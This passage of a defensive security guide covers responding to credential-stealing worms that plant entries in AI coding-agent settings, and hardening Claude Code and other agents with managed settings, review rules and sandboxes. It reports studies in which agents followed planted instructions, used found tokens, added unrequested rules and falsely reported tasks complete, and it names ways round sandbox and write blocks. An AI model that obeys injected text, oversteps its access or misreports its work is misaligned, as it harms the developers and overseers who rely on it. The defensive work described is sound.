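If the malicious entry is in a pull request that nobody has opened in an editor or agent, and no workflow has run on it, closing the request and searching for other copies may be enough. If a tool has loaded the entry, the team should assume that the entry's command ran.

Revoking stolen credentials is the usual first step after a theft, but with Miasma and related worms it could make things worse, because the malware can monitor a stolen GitHub token and run a command when the token stops working. The technical analyses differ on the details.

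| Analysis | What sets it off | What happens | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, June | GitHub no longer accepts the stolen token | A stored command can delete the home and Documents folders | The malware can install the monitor, but doesn't always |
| Microsoft (2026), June | Someone uses or revokes a planted decoy token | The malware deletes the home folder | Only "in some scenarios" |
| SafeDep, source code from June | GitHub rejects the stolen token in a check every 60 seconds | A fixed command deletes the home and Documents folders | Only on some machines, and for up to 72 hours |

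SafeDep's analysis is the most specific because SafeDep had the source code. The worm installs the monitor only when it has to use the victim's own token to send out stolen data, and only if the victim belongs to no organisation with enterprise-managed accounts. Microsoft's "decoy token" is probably a misreading, because JFrog identifies the text Microsoft quotes, a threat to destroy the owner's computer, as a marker in commit messages that carry a real stolen token.

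The code therefore does include the wipe, but many infected machines would not have had it. JFrog, Microsoft and SafeDep describe what the malware can do but don't document a machine that it erased. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, the software company Infinum's account of its response to the related Mini Shai-Hulud worm, states without qualification that revoking the token would have wiped the developer's home directory.

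Later versions may behave differently. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, examined the worm that spread through the npm packages keyv and cacheable in August. Its monitor also checked every 60 seconds, but it stopped after 24 hours, and the command came from the attacker, who could change it. Microsoft also found a destructive command in that wave. Because a team can't know at the start which version it has, it should follow the same order every time:

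1. Disconnect the machine from the network and leave it switched on. Marinho explains that an offline monitor receives no rejection from GitHub, so it doesn't run its command. Disconnecting also stops the theft of data, and switching the machine off would destroy evidence in its memory.
2. Copy the evidence, including the configuration entry, the script it ran, the logs and the folder `~/.config/gh-token-monitor/` if it exists. The monitor deletes its own files when it finishes. One of them records when it started, which helps to date the infection.
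3. Remove everything that could restart the malware, such as background services, hooks in user-level settings and folder-open tasks. For the poisoned Claude Code extension, this includes the attacker's SSH key and the start-up entries, which can remain after someone uninstalls the extension.
4. Revoke the credentials from a clean machine. Marinho starts with npm tokens, because the worm uses them to publish infected packages, and continues with GitHub, cloud and CI credentials. Issuing a new key isn't enough if the old one still works.
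5. Look for what the attacker did with the credentials, such as new public repositories, unexpected package releases, changed workflows and commits on other branches.
6. Rebuild the machine from a clean image, along with any CI runner that ran the malware. Removing the files on a published list doesn't show that nothing else is there.

The attacker can keep using the stolen token from elsewhere until step 4, so the team should finish the first three steps within hours and not wait for the monitor to expire. It should also disconnect every machine that held the same token, since a monitor on any machine left connected would still detect the revocation. JFrog found that a later version of the worm also copied itself to other machines over SSH, so the search should include servers that the developer could log in to.

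If a setting leaked a token but no unknown program ran, as can happen with a redirected address, the team can revoke the token immediately instead of disconnecting the machine first, because no malicious program is monitoring the token. A redirected address alone doesn't prove that no program ran, since the attacker's server may have sent the agent commands to run. If the session's history is missing or unclear, it is safer to disconnect first, which takes only a minute.

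Cleaning the repository needs similar care, because opening it in the wrong tool can restart the malware. Florescu made a mirror copy as evidence and a second clone with no working files, so the dropper was never on his disk as a file that a tool could run. He then reset each infected branch to the commit before the attack, because `git revert` would have added a new commit and left the dropper in the history for anyone to retrieve. Even after a reset, a commit can stay reachable by its identifier through copies of the project, so he sent GitHub the full list of malicious commits and asked for their permanent removal.

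## Enforced settings and review of changes

After a team removes an unwanted entry, whoever added it can often add it again the same way. Many teams respond by writing a rule such as "never edit `.claude/settings.json`" in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, but the model may not follow it. If the team instead puts a deny rule in a settings file, the harness blocks any matching action, whatever the model generates.

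### How many written rules have an enforced version

*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how often written instructions and enforced settings overlap in Claude Code. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files through GitHub's code search in August 2026 and extracted 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "never", "must" and "do not". A language model classed 870 as security rules and looked for a documented control that could apply each one without extra code. Two security practitioners then separately labelled a sample of 180.

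| Who judged the match | Security rules with a matching control |
|---|---|
| The language model, on all 870 rules | 16.6% |
| One practitioner, with a loose standard | 14.3% |
| Both practitioners, with a strict standard, after settling their disagreements | 4.4% (95% interval 2.6% to 6.7%) |

The range comes mostly from the standard for what counts as a match. "Do not run rails credentials" has a match under any standard, because a deny rule can block that command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none, because permission rules check commands and paths, not the contents of a commit. The model matched conditional rules too readily, such as one that allows `npm publish` only during a release, because a deny rule for that command would block the release too.

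Yan didn't count hooks as built-in controls, because somebody has to write the code for them. A hook or a secret scanner could enforce many of the unmatched rules, so 4.4% is the share of rules that match a built-in control. The extraction also missed about a third of the security rules in the files, and most of the projects were new and little known. Yan didn't run any agents, so the study doesn't measure how often models obey the unmatched rules.

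A reviewer can still use the method on one file by checking whether a permission rule, hook or CI check could enforce each security rule instead. A rule's wording is little help in judging this. The model found a match for 23% of the rules that began with "never" and 7% of those with "must", with wide margins of error.

Anthropic also warns that a command rule against `curl` doesn't stop `/usr/bin/curl`, or `curl` run inside another shell. A sandbox with a list of permitted domains covers both cases, because the operating system applies the sandbox to every program the command starts.

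### One rules file, four agents and a gate

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested both kinds of control on four agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The agents ran with approval prompts turned off, in small repositories that had either no rules file, a 278-word rules file or a neutral file of similar length. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code before the run.

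Three of the agents also faced four situations that invited a forbidden action: a refused request with a documented workaround marked "do not use", a powerful token beside a destructive command, a planted instruction to send a token elsewhere, and a recommendation to install an invented package. In the first three, a filter that did not use a model could block forbidden requests. The table shows in how many of 15 runs an agent took or attempted the forbidden action.

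| Temptation | No file, with gate | Rules file, with gate | Neutral file, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused request | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Destructive command | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Planted instruction | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Invented package (never gated) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests, which came from five runs of OpenCode with DeepSeek. Dhuri had meant to run the first two set-ups without the gate as well, but a script error prevented it. The study therefore can't show whether the rules file changes what an agent does at a boundary, though one result suggests that it might. OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs without the file. With the file, it sent a request with a found token in one of five runs, and the gate blocked that request.

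The file's clearest effect was on ordinary work. Codex CLI's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. One line of the file required idempotency keys, identifiers that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and Codex added them to parts of the program where the task didn't require them. Another line required agents to choose the strictest reading, which partly justified these additions. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported the task complete but failed most of the hidden tests.

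Written rules have some value. The AGENTS.md ban that Day and colleagues tested more than halved the success rate of planted scripts, though about a tenth of those attacks still succeeded. The effect of such rules also varies with the agent that reads them. The gate's results were uniform, but only for requests Dhuri had listed in advance, and no attacker was helping these agents look for a way around it.

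### What managed settings can lock

Claude Code gives managed settings priority over everything a developer or repository sets, but it still merges most lists, so developers can add their own allow rules to the organisation's. Anthropic provides separate settings that make it use only the managed entries.

| What to lock | Key | What the lock leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` | Nothing from settings files, so the team's own deny rules also have to move into the policy |
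| Permission modes | `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode`, `disableAutoMode` | Broad allow rules |
| Hooks | `allowManagedHooksOnly` | Hooks from the policy, from plugins it forces on, and from programs that embed Claude Code |
| MCP servers | `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` with `allowedMcpServers` | Every server that isn't on a deny list, if the administrator forgets the allow list |
| Plugin sources | `strictKnownMarketplaces`, `blockedMarketplaces` | Bad updates from an approved marketplace |
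| Skills, subagents, hooks and MCP servers together | `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` | The same components inside plugins |

A policy can also fail to apply without any warning. By default, Claude Code uses only the highest-ranked managed source that sets anything and ignores most of what the others contain. If an administrator sets one harmless option in Anthropic's web console, Claude Code ignores most of the stricter file on every laptop. Since version 2.1.242, `/status` lists the skipped sources. An administrator can combine all the sources by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to `merge`.

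File permissions can cause a similar failure. If an administrator makes the managed file readable only by root and no other managed source supplies a policy, Claude Code can't open the file and starts every session without a managed policy. According to Anthropic's August documentation, a managed file with broken JSON also contributed no settings, but by late November Claude Code refused to start if the JSON was broken.

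Anthropic recommends storing policies in the macOS managed preferences or the machine-wide Windows registry, because only an administrator can write there. A program with the user's permissions can write to the per-user Windows registry, so a policy there is only a default. A developer with administrator rights can change the policy in any of these locations, and the change lasts until the device-management system deploys the policy again.

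PromptArmor lists Codex's `requirements.toml` beside its counterpart, Claude Code's managed file. Administrators can use `requirements.toml` to restrict the approval policies, sandbox modes and MCP servers that users may choose. VS Code accepts policies through the operating system's management tools, and these can turn off global auto-approval, limit MCP servers and allow only listed extensions. Cursor puts most of its limits in the team's admin dashboard. These names and options change often, so an administrator should try to break each rule on a test machine before relying on it.

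Managed settings for Claude Code apply only to Claude Code. If a company blocks project hooks there, the hooks may still run in Cursor, which loads hooks from `.claude/settings.json` by default.

### What a repository file can no longer set

Anthropic has also removed some settings from the repository's control for every user, with no policy needed.

| Setting in `.claude/settings.json` | What happens | Since |
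|---|---|---|
| `permissions.defaultMode` set to `bypassPermissions` | Claude Code ignores it | 2.1.257 |
| `permissions.defaultMode` set to `auto` | Claude Code ignores it | No version given |
| `sandbox.allowUnsandboxedCommands` set to `true` | It can't override a developer's own `false` | 2.1.285 |
| `sandbox.filesystem.disabled` | Claude Code ignores it | No version given |
| `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting` | Claude Code ignores it | 2.1.319, when the key first appeared |
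| `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` | A repository can turn the block on but can't lift a developer's own | 2.1.257 |

The list is useful but doesn't cover the most dangerous entries. According to Anthropic, a repository's hooks, its allow rules and most of its environment variables still take effect once the user trusts the folder. A hook can do anything the blocked modes would have allowed, so updating Claude Code doesn't replace a review of the file.

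### Required reviewers and push rules

On GitHub, the CODEOWNERS file assigns path patterns to people or teams. GitHub requests their review when a pull request changes a matching file, but the pull request can merge without their approval unless the branch's rules require it. GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the branch that would receive the change, so a pull request can't remove its own reviewer by editing the file.

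The CODEOWNERS file should cover the hidden directories of every tool in use, `.mcp.json`, `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` in any folder, the scripts that hooks run, and CODEOWNERS itself. Only the last matching line applies to a file, so a catch-all line at the bottom can override all the more specific lines above it.

Required review covers only the branches that the rule names. It would have stopped Miasma's direct push to the main branch of mantine-datatable, if Florescu's own account had no exemption, but not the second malicious commit on a side branch. A push rule covers that case by rejecting any push, to any branch, that changes a listed path. GitHub has offered these path rules for private and internal repositories on paid plans, so a public project like his has to rely on branch rules.

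Both controls work only if an attacker can't change them. The attacker had a token belonging to the repositories' owner, which often lets its holder edit the rules as well as the files. An organisation can avoid this by setting the rules at organisation level, where a repository's administrators can't change them. A project with one maintainer has no second reviewer, so a short-lived token probably helps more.

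### Keeping the agent away from its own settings

Several of the agents described earlier changed their own configuration after reading injected text. Claude Code 2.1.314 added a setting to guard against this, `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`. It stops Claude's file-editing tools from writing outside the working directories and from changing Claude Code's settings files inside the project. Anthropic notes that it doesn't limit shell commands, MCP tools or the programs that hooks run, so an agent with terminal access could still change those files with a one-line command.

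Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands. An administrator can stop those commands from changing the settings files, and instruction files such as AGENTS.md, by adding the files to the sandbox's `denyWrite` list. Claude may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox unless `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is set to `false`. Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, unless `failIfUnavailable` is on. Hooks and MCP servers run outside the sandbox, so a malicious server could still rewrite the files.

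Ordinary file permissions may not protect a user-level settings file. If the developer owns a read-only file, any program the developer runs can make it writable again. If the administrator owns the file but the developer owns its folder, such a program can still replace the file, because the folder's permissions control deleting and renaming. Protecting the file therefore requires a protected folder or a management tool that restores the file.

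### Pinned packages and plugins

For an MCP server that the agent downloads from npm, a pin is an exact version number after the package name. The pin doesn't necessarily cover the package's own dependencies, whose versions npm may choose again at each installation. Installing the server in advance from a lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency, pins those too.

Plugins usually come from a Git repository, where a branch or tag can later point to different code. Pinning a plugin to a full commit hash is safer because Git computes the hash from the content. But the tool that installs the plugin has to check that it received that commit, and the reviewer has to check that the commit is the right one. AIR Security's Plugin4Shell disclosure in September 2026 concerned the need to verify pinned commits. Teams that pin plugins should check the disclosure and their vendor's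 advisory to see whether their version is affected.

The team can also test whether the tool enforces pins by pinning an installation to a commit that doesn't exist, on a disposable machine. The installation should fail. After a real installation, the team can compare the installed folder with its own clone at the approved commit.

The reviewer should check the hash and also confirm that the commit is on one of the project's own branches. GitHub stores a project's forks together, so a commit from a stranger's fork can appear under the original project's address. If the approved commit already contained malicious code, the pin keeps that code in place.

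### Which writer gets past which control

| Who writes the entry | Control that stops them | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| An outside contributor | Required review of the listed paths | A change that the reviewer misunderstands, or a CI job that loads it before the merge |
| A colleague with write access | Required review and push rules | An edit to a script or imported document that isn't on the list |
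| An attacker with a maintainer's token | Organisation-level push rules | Anything, if that maintainer is exempt or can change the rules |
| An installed package | Managed locks on hooks, MCP servers and permissions | Settings of other tools, and direct damage, since its code is already running |
| An agent that follows injected text | The write block and the sandbox together | Edits through an MCP server, or to instruction files that nobody listed |
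| The developer | Managed settings in a location only administrators can write to | Changes by a developer with administrator rights, or use of another agent |

Review and managed settings overlap less than they seem to, since review doesn't cover files in a laptop's home folder, and managed settings don't stop a bad commit from reaching colleagues who use a different tool. A company that can adopt only one should consider whose changes to configuration files worry it most.

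### What the controls cost

With `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, Claude Code hides the "always allow" choice and saves no new rules, so developers may answer the same prompts every day. Some will start approving without reading, and others will ask for broad rules in the managed file. The setting also breaks file saving in Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, when sessions ask before edits. Anthropic documents that these sessions can't show the prompt and report each write as blocked until the administrator adds allow rules for the right folders.

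Enforced settings can also disrupt work. With `failIfUnavailable` on, Claude Code doesn't start on platforms its sandbox doesn't support, including Windows without its Linux subsystem. Blocking project hooks also disables a team's protective hooks, such as those that stop destructive deletes, until somebody copies them into the policy. If developers can't write to the user settings file, choices such as the default model last only one session.

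Review slows down harmless changes. If the security team must approve every line in AGENTS.md, developers will keep their instructions in private files that nobody reviews. Dividing pull request approvals the same way as for the baseline avoids most of this, because the project's own team can then approve style rules.

Exceptions build up because removing them solves no immediate problem. In Claude Code, an administrator can put each exception in its own file in the `managed-settings.d` folder, with the owner and an end date in the filename, and delete the file when the date passes. The security file should come last alphabetically because Claude Code merges the files in that order, and for a setting with a single value, the later file replaces the earlier one. Otherwise, an exception called `90-payments.json` could turn off a lock set in `20-security.json`.

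### A minimal set and a fuller one

The left-hand column is for a handful of developers who manage their own laptops. Its setup takes an afternoon and needs no paid plan for public repositories. The right-hand column is for organizations with device management and a security team. Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization* lists more Claude Code controls for administrators.

| Area | Small team | Large organisation |
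|---|---|---|
| Version | Everyone on 2.1.314 or later | `requiredMinimumVersion` in managed settings, which stops older copies from starting |
| Changes in repositories | CODEOWNERS for configuration paths, with required review on the main branch | The same at organisation level, plus push rules on private repositories |
| Permission modes | `disableBypassPermissionsMode` in each developer's user settings | The same key in managed settings, with managed permission rules only |
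| The agent's own settings | The write block, committed in the project file and repeated in user settings | The write block and a compulsory sandbox with no unsandboxed retries |
| Hooks and MCP servers | No project hooks without a named owner, and exact package versions | Managed hooks only, and a managed list of servers |
| Plugins | A few, each read by one person and pinned to a commit | An internal marketplace of approved commits |
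| Other agents | The same review paths | A tested policy for each permitted agent |
| Exceptions | A sentence in the pull request | An owner and an end date |

A small team should start with the CODEOWNERS file, since it covers every tool. A large organisation should try the managed locks on one team first and log what they would have blocked, because it will find legitimate hooks and servers in the first week that are missing from the baseline.
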